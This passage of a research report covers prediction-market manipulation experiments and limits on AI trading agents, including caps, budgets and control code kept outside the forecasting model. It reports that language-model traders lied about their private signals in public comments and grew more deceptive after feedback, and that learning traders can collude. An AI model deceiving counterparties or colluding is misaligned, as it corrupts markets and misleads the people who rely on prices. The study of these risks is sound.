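| Number of comments at or above the median | 6.9 | 8.4 | 0.071 |
| Total volume at or above the median | 6.9 | 8.1 | 0.191 |

All five differences go in the expected direction, but only the one for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level, and one significant result out of five comparisons is not strong evidence. The features are also correlated, since a market with many traders tends to have more comments and more volume, and nobody assigned the features at random. Recent trading is still the most believable of the five, because a price set by an automated market maker cannot recover if nobody trades.

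Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, which had 56 on average, 63% of the push to the price remained after a week.

### The follow-up with redeemable currency

People may correct prices more eagerly for real money. In September 2024 Manifold announced markets in a second currency, Sweepcash, which users could redeem for dollars at roughly one to one, less a 5% fee. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment on 110 of these markets between December 2024 and February 2025, this time without a control group. They pushed prices by 4 points instead of 5 because a draft of their first study was circulating and they worried that traders would recognize a string of identical 5-point bets. The pushes cost $15.72 on average and $175 at most.

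The initial gap of 8 points fell to 5.9 after one day and 4.6 after six, so 58% of the push remained. The 95% interval for the six-day gap is 1.8 to 7.5 points, or 22% to 93% of the push. Manifold closed the Sweepcash markets before the researchers could collect a seventh day of prices for all of them.

Prices seemed to recover faster in the Sweepcash markets than in the mana markets, but the Sweepcash markets were also busier. Among markets with some trading in the day before the push, traders reversed 43% of the push in the Sweepcash markets and 51% in the mana markets. Real money therefore made no obvious difference, although a moderate difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 110.

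### Earlier tests that found quick recoveries

These results contradict what most researchers believed. Rasooly and Rozzi cite a 2004 review by Wolfers and Zitzewitz, which concluded that manipulation has little visible effect on prices after a short transition.

The closest earlier experiment took place on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange run by the University of Iowa. For *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, Rhode and Strumpf (2006) traded there on 11 dates during the 2000 presidential campaign, using a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which candidate to support. Iowa ran one market on who would win the most votes and another on each party's share of the vote. They placed 15 bets, trading in both markets on four dates and in only one on the other seven. They staked $3,116 in total, about 2% of all trading, and traded late in the evening, when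 few people would be watching.

Half an hour after a trade, the price in the winner market had moved by 2.5 cents on average. Measured as a return on the contract, half of the effect disappeared within two hours and all of it within twelve. When the researchers traded in only one market, the price in the other hardly moved, which suggests that traders did not mistake the push for news. Prices recovered more slowly, in about a day, when the researchers traded in both markets at once. Recovery was also slower for the trades in October and November.

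With 11 dates, the experiment could not have detected a small long-term effect. After two hours, half of the average effect remained, but it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Rasooly and Rozzi pushed prices in 556 markets, enough to detect a gap of a few points even after weeks of unrelated news.

Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, ran an experiment in racetrack betting, where the odds depend on how much money is bet on each horse. He placed bets of $500 and $1,000, cancelled them before the race, and compared each horse with another that had started at similar odds. The bets visibly moved the odds, but their net effect on other people's betting was close to zero. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, he cancelled about 12 minutes after betting, and the effect vanished within about 20 minutes.

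The odds recovered so quickly largely because Camerer cancelled his bets. Once he had taken his money back, the odds could stay distorted only if other bettors had followed him. His experiment therefore tests whether a bet persuades people, not how quickly they trade against a position that stays in place. The evidence on persuasion is also ambiguous. In a working paper with the same title, Camerer (1996) concluded that bettors had not mistaken his bets for information, but the published version suggests that some did and others did not, and that their reactions roughly offset each other.

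Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) paid some participants in laboratory markets to manipulate the price. According to Rhode and Strumpf, the manipulators could not make the price less predictive. In later experiments by Deck, Lin and Porter, single-minded and well-funded manipulators could, so the laboratory evidence is mixed. Laboratory traders are typically students with simple, artificial information, such as clues about the number of balls in an urn, and few experimenters can afford to run more than a handful of markets.

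Manipulation can also do harm without distorting the price. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) asked participants acting as managers to make decisions using market prices. The managers made too little use of the prices when manipulators were present, and they made worse decisions when they merely suspected manipulation, even if there was none. A limit that people know about and trust might therefore be worth having even if it rarely stops anyone, though the experiment did not test one.

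### Why the results differ

Size alone cannot explain why some pushes lasted and others did not, because the Iowa pushes were smaller than the ones on Manifold and still disappeared within hours. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that their pushes on Manifold lasted because a change of 5 points still left a plausible price, whereas a huge jump would look suspicious. The 2004 presidential market on the exchange TradeSports fits this idea. On 15 October a single trader's sales drove George W. Bush's price from 54 to 10 within three minutes, and Rhode and Strumpf find that the price was back to normal about three minutes after the selling stopped.

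The number of people paying attention probably matters more. In Iowa, about a thousand active traders traded a few presidential contracts, while the average Manifold market had attracted 27 traders in total before the push, and many had no trades the day before. Manifold markets that had traded recently also recovered faster, which is consistent with this explanation.

Traders also find it easier to correct a price when they agree on what it should be. Racegoers repeatedly see the same kinds of race, and Iowa's traders had a second market on the same election for comparison. Prices recovered more slowly when Rhode and Strumpf pushed both markets, which supports this explanation, although the evidence comes from four dates and has wide error margins. They point out that someone with inside information would also trade in both markets, so other traders had more reason to take the move seriously.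 A forecasting agent acting on its own forecast would also trade in both, which would remove the comparison that might have exposed an error in the forecast.

Racetrack bets resolve sooner than those in the other cases. A bettor who corrects the odds gets paid within minutes, but a Manifold trader might have had to wait until the end of 2025. Bettors at the track also tend to wait until just before the race, so an early bet looks less like an insider's. Within the Iowa experiment, however, the early pushes faded in about two and a half hours while the late ones took a day, even though traders had less time left to wait for payment. Rhode and Strumpf suspect that newer, less experienced traders had arrived by then.

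Iowa's rules may have helped as well. The exchange limited each trader's investment to $500, so traders had little reason to fear that one rich speculator would keep pushing the price, as Rhode and Strumpf note. If so, a budget limit both restricts the manipulator and makes other traders more willing to bet against a suspicious price. No experiment has compared the same market with and without such a limit.

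No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. The effect of a push in the biggest markets is also unclear. Rasooly and Rozzi predict that a push of a given size would last longer there, because reversing it would take more money and traders would be more likely to mistake it for information. But in their data, the Manifold markets with more trading recovered faster, which is weak evidence against the prediction.

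### What small pushes mean for limits

A lasting push does not necessarily make a price much less accurate. If a price is well calibrated, shifting it by 5 points raises its expected squared error by 0.0025 (0.05²). For an event with a 50% chance, that is an increase of 1%, from 0.25 to 0.2525. Such a push matters mainly when the price is near a threshold that people act on or report. Even a brief push can serve a manipulator who wants publicity. The TradeSports attack involved about $21,000 of trading and got widespread press coverage. By comparison, Rhode and Strumpf put the price of a full-page advertisement in the Wall Street Journal at $200,000.

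Rasooly and Rozzi traded only once in each market, and they argue that a manipulator who made repeated bets of varying size could have a larger effect. If someone pushed a price up by 5 points every week, and each push faded at the rate Rasooly and Rozzi measured, the price would be about 16 points too high just after the fourth push. Other traders might well notice the pattern before then, so this is closer to an upper estimate than a forecast.

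Limits on a trader's total activity in the market work better against this than a cap on the size of a single trade or a price-change limit of 5 points, neither of which would stop it. In an LMSR market with b = 1000 that starts at 0.50, the first push uses up a position limit of 200 contracts. A budget limit of $200 for the whole market runs out during the second push, but a limit of $200 per week would allow all four pushes.

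A $200 limit would have made no difference on Manifold, however, because each push in the main experiment cost at most $2 and all 556 together cost at most $1,112.

That total suggests that an agent could also gain influence by trading in a very large number of thin markets. The experiment did not test this, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. Rasooly and Rozzi pushed prices up and down at random, so their effects on different questions tended to cancel out. A forecasting agent with a consistent bias would push in the same direction everywhere. If it overestimated the chance of dramatic events by 5 points and traded in 5,000 markets like these, it could make the whole site look more alarming for at most $10,000, while staying under any per-market cap above $2.

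A limit on the agent's total spending across all markets would reduce this risk, but it would also restrict an accurate agent in thin markets, where it could help most. Thin markets that fail to correct a bad price are equally slow to reach an accurate one without help.

A record-linked budget suits the problem better, because an agent that trades in thousands of markets builds up a record quickly. If the questions are independent and have roughly even odds, a constant bias of 5 percentage points can be distinguished from bad luck after about 400 have resolved. Until then, the owner or the exchange would have to keep the agent's total budget small. Questions that share a cause, such as hundreds of contracts on one election, would count as far fewer independent questions.

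## Experiments with AI agents as traders

A strict limit on a forecasting agent does little harm if the agent forecasts badly, as nearly all of them did until recently. By late 2026, the best agents had almost caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But there was still little evidence that they could beat a market price, which matters more for an agent that trades.

### How accurate AI forecasters are

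The forecasting site Metaculus compares bots with a team of experienced human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's score in each comparison since 2024. A score of 0 would mean the bots did as well as the Pros.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
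| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935), although four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI systems could overtake the Pros by mid-2027.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, supports the same conclusion. According to Epoch AI, it combines questions from prediction markets with questions generated from databases. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all come from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it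 sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is reasonable. It does not apply to the Metaculus results, where bots and people answer the same questions in the same season.

An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs finished second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, so many people can now afford to build a good forecasting agent. But the human entrants may not have been the world's best, and the questions all resolved within about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

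AI forecasters may also be weaker on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) describes a test from about a year earlier in which they did significantly worse on these questions. An owner could reasonably set a tighter limit for markets on conditional questions until newer results appear.

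The forecasters do much less well when compared with market prices. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum author, analysed the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. On market questions, 442 of them scored worse than the price they had been given. None beat it by a statistically significant margin after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, 527 tests at the 5% level would produce about 26 false positives by chance.

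An agent can be less accurate than the price and still improve it. Suppose the price typically misses the correct probability by 10 points and the agent by 12, and their errors are independent. An average that gives the agent 41% of the weight would miss by only 7.7 points. An agent with no budget limit on the LMSR would replace the price with its own forecast and raise the typical error to 12. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because the agent and the other traders read the same news, the best weight for the agent falls to 8% and the benefit almost disappears, so limiting the agent would sacrifice very little accuracy.

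### Four puzzles for three traders

A market made up of agents may fail to combine what they know if the agents cannot learn from each other's trades. Forecasting tournaments do not test this ability. Galanis tested it in LMSR markets with three language-model traders, each of which received private information. The traders' combined information was always enough to determine the answer with certainty.

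Traders in each market bet on whether a company's profits would exceed a threshold. The answer depended on three yes/no signals, such as whether sales in a certain country would exceed a million. Each signal was equally likely to be yes or no. The traders knew the rules but not all the signals. The table shows the four levels of difficulty and the price each trader should set in turn if all of them reason correctly and trade on their best estimate.

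| Level | Each trader sees | YES pays if | Actual signals | Correct prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One signal | At least two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.75, 1, 1 |
| Medium | One signal | All three are yes | Yes, yes, no | 0.25, 0.50, 0 |
| Hard | One signal | All three are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.25, 0.50, 1 |
| Very hard | The other two traders' signals | Exactly two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.50, 0.50, 0 |

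At the hard level, the first trader sees a yes and knows there is a 25% chance that the other two signals are both yes. The second trader sees the price of 0.25 and infers that the first signal is yes, because a no would have sent the price to 0. The second trader's own signal is also yes, so only the third is unknown and the price should rise to 0.50. The third trader can then determine the answer.

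At the very hard level, the traders have to learn from a price that does not move:

1. Trader 1 sees that signals 2 and 3 are yes. The answer depends on signal 1, so the price should be 0.50. If signals 2 and 3 were both no, it would be 0.
2. Trader 2 sees that signals 1 and 3 are yes and also sets the price at 0.50. If signal 3 were no, trader 2 would know from the first price that signal 2 was yes, and could work out the answer.
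3. Trader 3 therefore knows that signal 3 is yes. Signals 1 and 2 are visibly yes as well, so all three are, and the price should fall to 0.

This is a version of a well-known logic puzzle about people who can see everyone's hat but their own. The models could describe the puzzle when asked about it separately, but none seems to have recognized it in the market.

### How often the market reached the answer

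The first wave, in January 2026, had 1,772 markets. Galanis used eight models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, in twelve teams. Markets lasted three, six or nine rounds, with one trade per round, and opened at a price of 0.30, 0.50 or 0.70. Some markets allowed public comments, and in some Galanis told agents to consider profits in later rounds as well as the current one. Before each trade, the software calculated for the agents how different orders would move the price.

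The markets' median probability for the correct answer was almost 1 at the easy and medium levels, 0.73 at the hard level, 0.50 at the very hard level and 0.91 overall. Galanis points out that most people in similar experiments also manage only about two steps of reasoning about what others know.

The median log loss was 0.089, but the mean was 5.18 because a minority of markets ended near certainty on the wrong answer. Each agent had enough money to cause such an error alone. It started with £1,000, which could move the price from 0.50 to 0.99998 in a market where b was 100.

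More capable models produced fewer markets with very large errors. Galanis measured capability by a composite of benchmark scores, and team averages ranged from 7 to 46. Going from the bottom to the top of that range reduced the mean log loss by 8.6 but had no detectable effect on the median market's log loss.

In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the table below, a market is right if its final price was within 0.1 of the correct value, confidently wrong if the price was more than 0.9 away, and undecided if the price was about 0.50.

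| Level | Right, January | Right, April | Confidently wrong, January | Confidently wrong, April | Undecided, January | Undecided, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 68.5% | 80.6% | 5.8% | 0% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Medium | 69.3% | 100% | 15.2% | 0% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Hard | 44.0% | 51.4% | 26.4% | 18.8% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Very hard | 18.7% | 16.7% | 30.3% | 10.4% | 37.6% | 66.0% |

At the very hard level, the newer models made fewer confident errors and hedged more, but they did not find the answer more often. The four most capable teams from January had already shown this pattern, with 9.0% confidently wrong and 56.2% undecided. At the hard level, the newer models were confidently wrong slightly more often than those four teams (18.8% against 16.0%), so confident errors did not steadily decline as capability increased.

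A price of 0.50 limits the damage, but someone who reads it as an even chance will not realize that the traders collectively know the answer.

### Comments, longer markets and feedback

Public comments did not make the markets more accurate, although three honest comments would have revealed the answer. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of 0.83 in the mean log loss, or about 7% of a standard deviation. One likely reason the comments did not help is that the agents withheld information. Their private explanations averaged 84 words and their public comments 40, and they sometimes lied about their signals in the comments.

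Running the markets for longer or telling the agents to plan ahead made no detectable difference either. The opening price had no clear effect on average, but the experiment could not measure that effect precisely. At the very hard level, the worst markets were worse when the opening price was closer to the truth. Changing the opening price is only a mild test of manipulation, since a real manipulator can keep trading.

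Galanis then ran another 1,728 markets in which the agents first read a summary of the earlier results, including the finding that comments had not helped. Accuracy did not improve, and the agents became more secretive and deceptive in their comments. This comparison is weaker than the others because Galanis ran these markets after the first wave instead of assigning the feedback at random within a single wave. Still, the results do not suggest that telling agents about past failures can replace a limit in code.

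### What a tighter budget would have done

Galanis did not vary the agents' budgets, but the results allow a rough estimate of a tight limit's effect. If each of the three traders could spend only £17 in a market that opened at 0.50, they could not move the price below 0.30 or above 0.70, even if they all traded in the same direction.

The limit would turn a correct price of 1 into 0.70, which raises the squared error from 0 to 0.09. It would also keep a confidently wrong price at 0.70, reducing the squared error from 1 to 0.49. The gain from one prevented disaster therefore equals the loss from between five and six weakened correct prices. The limit pays off if more than about 15% of confident prices are wrong. From the shares that Galanis reports, the actual percentages were:

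| Level | Confident prices that were wrong, January | Confident prices that were wrong, April |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8% | 0% |
| Medium | 18% | 0% |
| Hard | 38% | 27% |
| Very hard | 62% | 38% |

By this measure, the tight limit would have helped the January models at every level except the easiest, and the April models only at the two harder levels. The estimate excludes markets with intermediate prices, and agents might trade differently under a limit. The limit would look better under log loss, which penalises confident errors heavily.

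The best limit thus depends on the question as well as the agent, and an operator usually does not know in advance how much reasoning a question needs. An agent's success on easy questions is also poor evidence of how it will perform on hard ones. The April models never made a confident error on easy or medium questions, so a budget linked to their record on those questions would have grown quickly just before they reached the hard ones, where more than a quarter of their confident prices were wrong.

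Profits in these markets partly reflected skill. An agent's profit rose with its own capability and fell with the average capability of its team. But the order of trading also mattered. After adjusting for other factors, Galanis estimates that the third trader made about £20 on average, while the first lost £58 and the second £100. A record-linked budget would need to adjust for trading order to avoid rewarding agents for trading last.

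### Teams of one model and mixed teams

Eight of the twelve January teams consisted of three copies of one model, and the other four combined different models. Galanis compares them by the spread of capability scores within each team, which is zero for a team of copies. A wider spread had no detectable effect on the mean or median log loss in the first wave, but it slightly reduced the error in the worse markets. For the team of Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, the estimated reduction at the 80th percentile is about 0.4, which is small compared with the log loss of 34.5 in the worst markets.

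These results are weak evidence on whether mixing models protects a market from shared mistakes. The measure would not distinguish three different models with the same capability score from three copies of one model. Only four teams were mixed, and each model in them always had the same place in the trading order, so that order could partly explain differences between teams.

Copies of a model were also less redundant here than they would be in many real markets, because each had a different private signal. At the easy level, three copies could pool their information successfully, but they would have had nothing to pool if they had all read the same news.

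### Agents and researchers in the same market

People have also traded alongside software agents. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes markets on whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The markets ran in April 2023 and covered 30 studies from six fields, and 97 researchers took part.

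Chakravorti and colleagues trained the agents, which were not language models, on the results of 402 earlier replication studies. The training used 41 features of each paper, such as its statistical evidence and the journal that published it. Each agent represented one earlier paper and bought contracts when a new paper resembled it and the price was low enough.

Each agent had $500, so that it would not run out of money during the 12-hour market, while each participating researcher had $25 per market. Chakravorti and colleagues limited the agents' influence by restricting their trades rather than their budgets. Nobody could trade more than one contract at a time, and a software setting limited how many agents could trade in any second. The team tuned this setting and the market's liquidity to balance the influence of agents and people.

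The people kept a lot of influence. For one marketing study, the agents alone priced replication at 0.76, while the market with both agents and people ended at 0.35. The finding replicated, so the agents alone were closer. The people's influence suggests that an operator can restrain well-funded agents by slowing their trading, without reducing their budgets. But the experiment did not compare different settings, so it did not measure how much this restraint helped accuracy.

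The next table shows the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the final price and the outcome (1 if the study replicated, 0 if not). Chakravorti and colleagues ran human-only markets in just three of the fields.

| Field | People only | Agents and people | Agents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 0.378 | 0.523 | 0.528 |
| Economics | 0.414 | 0.411 | 0.452 |
| Sociology | 0.536 | 0.424 | 0.472 |
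| Political science | – | 0.386 | 0.480 |
| Education | – | 0.488 | 0.458 |
| Marketing | – | 0.490 | 0.430 |

In the 15 studies for which Chakravorti and colleagues report all three types of market, the average error was 0.443 for people alone, 0.453 for the hybrid and 0.484 for agents alone. These results support a weaker conclusion than theirs, which is that hybrid markets consistently matched or outperformed the alternatives. The true error for people alone may be even lower, because the paper lists a human price of 0.23 in one sociology market but also a prediction that the study would replicate, and these cannot both be right. If the price was actually 0.77, the error for people alone in sociology falls to 0.428.

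None of the groups forecast very well, since a price of 0.50 in every market would have given an error of 0.50. The agents on their own hardly distinguished studies that replicated, which they priced at 0.67 on average, from those that did not, which they priced at 0.66. All their prices fell between 0.61 and 0.76. Restricting such agents would have lost little accuracy. The experiment covered 30 studies and used agents built before the current language models, so it is more useful as an example of how to balance influence than as evidence about what today's agents can add.

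### Learning traders that collude

In the experiments described so far, each agent traded for itself. Galanis reports that Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found in simulations that AI traders can collude, which weakens competition and makes the market less efficient. The simulated traders used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and repeats the ones that bring higher rewards. Such programs can learn to collude without anyone telling them to.

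The earlier example of Kyle's model, in which market makers see only the total of all orders, shows why collusion can pay. Without a manipulator, two traders with the same information expect to make $236 each if they compete. If they hold back to 2,500 contracts each, they trade like a single informed trader and share that trader's $500:

| | Typical order per trader | Expected profit per trader | Typical error in the price |
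|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 3,536 | $236 | 12 cents |
| Holding back | 2,500 | $250 | 14 cents |

The price becomes less accurate because it reflects less of the traders' information. But each trader has an incentive to cheat. If one orders 3,750 contracts while the other sticks to 2,500, the first can expect to make $281, and the other's profit falls to $188.

Learning programs could learn to keep their orders small in at least two ways. They could learn that a large order leads the other trader to place large orders in later rounds, which makes the first one unprofitable overall. This requires programs to detect each other's large orders from the price, which should be harder when there are many uninformative orders. They could also stop placing large orders after a few unlucky losses, before learning that such orders are profitable on average. If several programs share this flaw, they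 will all trade too little, even if none retaliates.

Capping each trader's position does not prevent collusion, because colluding traders order less than they would if they competed. A position limit of 2,500 contracts would hold two honest competitors to the order size that colluders prefer. It would also restrict an outsider with the same information who could otherwise profit from trading against the distorted price. Collusion should be easiest to sustain when only a few agents have the information.

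Galanis did not test for collusion, but the results are mildly reassuring about retaliation by language models because the agents showed no sign of planning across rounds. For example, a trader has nothing to lose by revealing a signal after their last trade, yet the first two traders in the longer markets were not clearly more open at that point. But agents that learn from thousands of rounds of trading may not need to plan across rounds to retaliate.

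### Errors that many agents share

Agents can move a price together without any collusion if they make the same mistake. Suppose 100 agents have equal influence, each typically misses the correct probability by 10 points, and any two agents' errors have a correlation of r. The typical error of their average is

10 · √(r + (1 − r)/100)

| Correlation between errors | Typical error of the average | Equivalent number of independent agents |
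|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 points | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 points | 9 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 points | 2 |

If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of agents could not reduce the error below 7.1 points. A cap on each agent prevents any one from dominating the average, but it does not make their errors less similar. A hundred small agents with the same flaw can also move the price as far as one large agent, because their budgets add up.

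The ten language-model traders in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* shared many of their errors, but it is unknown how strongly agents' errors are correlated on real exchanges. Wilson found that a team of all 274 Metaculus bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, much worse than the ten best bots. Adding more bots therefore does not necessarily improve a forecast, although the additional bots may have been weaker.

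Shared errors could have several sources. A co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that some of the company's customers already use its forecasts when they trade. A mistake in one forecast could reach a market through several otherwise unconnected traders. Telling the Future notes that agents often cannot read web pages that rely on JavaScript. If the key evidence is on such a page, agents from different companies could all miss it.

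### What a cap on a group would have to identify

An exchange could instead limit the combined influence of related agents. In the earlier example of eight copies that each hold 5% of the money, a group cap of 10% would cut their combined weight in the price from 40% to 10%. The difficulty is deciding which agents belong to a group.

Ownership is the easiest connection to check, but checking it misses customers who each run a copy of the same agent. The exchange could require owners to declare which model and forecasting service their agents use, but it would have no simple way to verify the answers. The name of a model is also not enough. Hindustan Times reports that some of the best systems combine models from different companies, so two systems may share only some of their models. Agents with entirely different models may also buy the same data.

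The exchange could also look for accounts that trade in the same direction at the same time. But that would flag independent traders who correctly react to the same news, and capping them would slow the price's response to that news.

Comparing errors after questions resolve would be more informative. The exchange would need to measure each agent's error relative to the market price, because a surprising outcome makes nearly everyone wrong at once. Agents are probably related if they repeatedly depart from the price in the same wrong direction. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detection, the exchange would need about 85 independent questions to detect a correlation of 0.3 between two agents' errors, and about 780 to detect a correlation of 0.1. If an owner switches to a new model, much of that evidence becomes obsolete.

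Agents in a correctly identified group may still have different information. Three copies of one model with different private signals, as in Galanis's experiment, can each add new information to the price, and a cap that treated them as a single trader would suppress some of it. The exchange would therefore need to know how much the agents' information and errors overlap, which it cannot tell from the model's name.

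## Agents trading real money: keeping the limits outside the forecasting model

An owner knows what their agent runs on and can stop an order before it is sent, while an exchange can only guess which agents share a flaw. The simplest way to build an agent is to let a language model decide what to buy and how much to spend, and to put any limits in its instructions. The alternative is to split the software in two. One part analyzes the subject, such as weather, elections or oil prices, and produces only a probability. The other is ordinary code that works the same way for every subject. It tracks the budget and total exposure, halts trading after heavy losses, keeps the list of permitted markets and logs every decision.

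The split makes the limits easy to test. A developer can feed the control code a forecast of 0.999 for every market and check that it never overspends. The owner can also replace the forecasting model without touching the limits. But the limits hold only if every order passes through the control code, so the model must not have the account's trading keys or permission to edit the settings.

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviews 185 studies and concludes that trading agents need safety layers outside the model's reasoning. It finds that researchers often mention such layers but rarely describe them in enough detail for others to reproduce them.

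### One order through Raven-Agent

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, describe Raven-Agent, which uses this split to trade real money on Polymarket. On 20 March 2026, it considered whether crude oil would reach $100 by the end of the month. An order goes through six steps:

1. **Evidence.** The agent fetched 1,544 markets, filtered them down to 92 and chose 12 for closer analysis. It saved prices, rules and other evidence in a timestamped file.
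2. **Probability.** The model started from the market's 65.4% for YES. It subtracted 20 points because only official settlement prices counted, 17 because notes on the market's page mentioned oil only at "70+", 10 because little time was left, and 0.4 because of the comments. That left 18% for YES and 82% for NO.
3. **Ranking.** NO cost 34.6 cents, so the model expected a profit of $1.37 per dollar. Raven-Agent scales this figure to 30 days, which favours markets that resolve soon, and keeps the four best candidates.
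4. **Stake.** The full Kelly bet was 72.5% of the bankroll. Raven-Agent uses a quarter of the Kelly bet because its forecasts are uncertain, so it proposed 18.1%, or $1,812 from a bankroll of $10,000. The code can reduce a stake if the market is thin or the round's total is too high.
5. **Risk gate.** Fixed code checks the order against the limits below.
6. **Execution.** Surviving orders go to the exchange, which must fill each one completely or cancel it.

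The evidence for this forecast was weak. In the published trace, the model inferred the oil price from notes on the market's page, and the order book did not match the recorded market price. Even so, the requested stake was almost a fifth of the bankroll.

The risk gate has five hard limits:

- a cap on the size of each trade;
- a cap on the total value of open positions;
- a cap on the money in all contracts about the same event;
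- a stop loss, which closes a position once its loss exceeds a set fraction of its cost;
- a drawdown halt, which blocks new positions once the account has fallen too far below its peak.

It also rejects orders that rely on outdated data or involve markets outside the permitted list. The paper does not give the thresholds for the five limits, the same gap that Xia and colleagues found elsewhere.

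### What the gate does to a confident mistake

Suppose an agent with $10,000 is trading a contract priced at 0.50, and the gate reduces any order above $200 to that amount:

| Forecast | Quarter-Kelly stake | Stake after the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | $100 | $100 |
| 0.60 | $500 | $200 |
| 0.95 | $2,250 | $200 |

Any forecast above 0.54 leads to the same order, so the cap holds however confident the model is. Without it, the largest request would stake 22.5% of the bankroll, even if the event had only an even chance. The cap reduces expected profit if the model is right. When the true probability is 0.95 and enough contracts are on offer at 50 cents, the capped $200 stake has an expected profit of $180, compared with $2,025 for the full request.

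A cap on each trade is not enough by itself. An agent that trades every 15 minutes could commit the whole $10,000 in about half a day by placing fifty $200 orders. The caps on each event and on total exposure prevent this.

The stop loss can make the agent worsen a price distortion. Suppose the agent spends $200 in an LMSR market with b = 1000, which raises the price from 0.50 to 0.591 and gives it 367 contracts. A manipulator then pushes the price down to 0.40. At that price, the agent's position is worth 27% less than it cost, so a 25% stop loss makes the agent sell everything. The sale lowers the price further, to 0.316, when buying would have helped correct it.

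### The same forecasts under five trading rules

Wang and colleagues tested their trading rules by replaying archived decisions from the live agent. All five policies received the same forecasts and prices. They differed only in which forecasts they traded on and how much they staked:

- *Forecast-only* stakes $10 on every contract the model considers underpriced.
- *Edge-proportional* buys the same contracts and spends the same total, but stakes more when the forecast is further from the price.
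- *Edge-filter* stakes $10 only when the forecast is more than 5 points above the price.
- *Raven-Agent (fixed)* stakes $10 on each trade that passes its filters and risk checks.
- *Raven-Agent (full)* makes the same trades with quarter-Kelly stakes.

| Policy | Trades | Total staked | Return | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast-only | 58 | $580 | −10.7% | −24.7% to +3.2% |
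| Edge-proportional | 58 | $580 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
| Edge-filter | 48 | $480 | −9.3% | −25.1% to +6.8% |
| Raven-Agent (fixed) | 42 | $420 | −4.7% | −20.6% to +11.5% |
| Raven-Agent (full) | 42 | $820 | +15.9% | +3.8% to +30.0% |

The first two policies come close to testing a cap on each trade, because a cap low enough to affect every order would make all the stakes equal. Equal stakes reduced the loss from $322 to $62. The model was often badly wrong when it disagreed most with the market, so betting more on those forecasts made the loss much larger.

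On the 42 trades that passed Raven-Agent's checks, however, equal stakes lost $20, while quarter-Kelly stakes made $131. A tight cap therefore hurts when an agent's confidence is informative, even though it helps when that confidence is misleading.

Raven-Agent's checks removed 16 of the forecast-only trades. Together, those 16 lost $42 of the $160 staked on them. This is encouraging, but the intervals for the two policies overlap heavily. With equal stakes, the checks reduced the loss but did not eliminate it. The profit appeared when quarter-Kelly sizing was added.

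The sample is too small to settle the matter. The confidence intervals also treat the trades as independent, although many were probably bets that something dramatic would not happen. All seven positions the agent held when Wang and colleagues recorded its account were on NO. They report 59 decisions to open a position, 44 executable orders and only 18 matching purchases, but do not fully reconcile these numbers with the 58 and 42 trades in the replay. Much of the result may therefore rest on orders the live agent never completed.

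A larger set of 132 trades with $10 stakes returned 5.9% (interval −4.5% to +16.1%), but it has no unfiltered group for comparison. In live trading, the agent had made $53.92 over 20 predictions.

In the main archive, the forecasts had an average squared error of 0.329 on resolved contracts, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. The replay is therefore better evidence about controlling a weak forecaster than about controlling a strong one.

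### Six models with $10,000 each

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, gave language models much more control. From 12 January to 9 March 2026, six models traded on Kalshi with $10,000 of real money each. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model could search the web and decide what to trade and how much to stake. They all lost money:

| Model | To 14 February | From 15 February | Whole period |
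|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −7.2% | −9.5% | −16.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (checkpoint) | −4.4% | −16.3% | −20.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | −11.9% | −9.8% | −20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7.2% | −20.2% | −25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3% | −7.0% | −30.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −26.8% | −5.4% | −30.8% |

(The middle column is calculated from the reported first-phase returns and final balances.) All six models are now outdated, so the size of their losses is a poor guide to current agents, but the way the limits worked is still informative.

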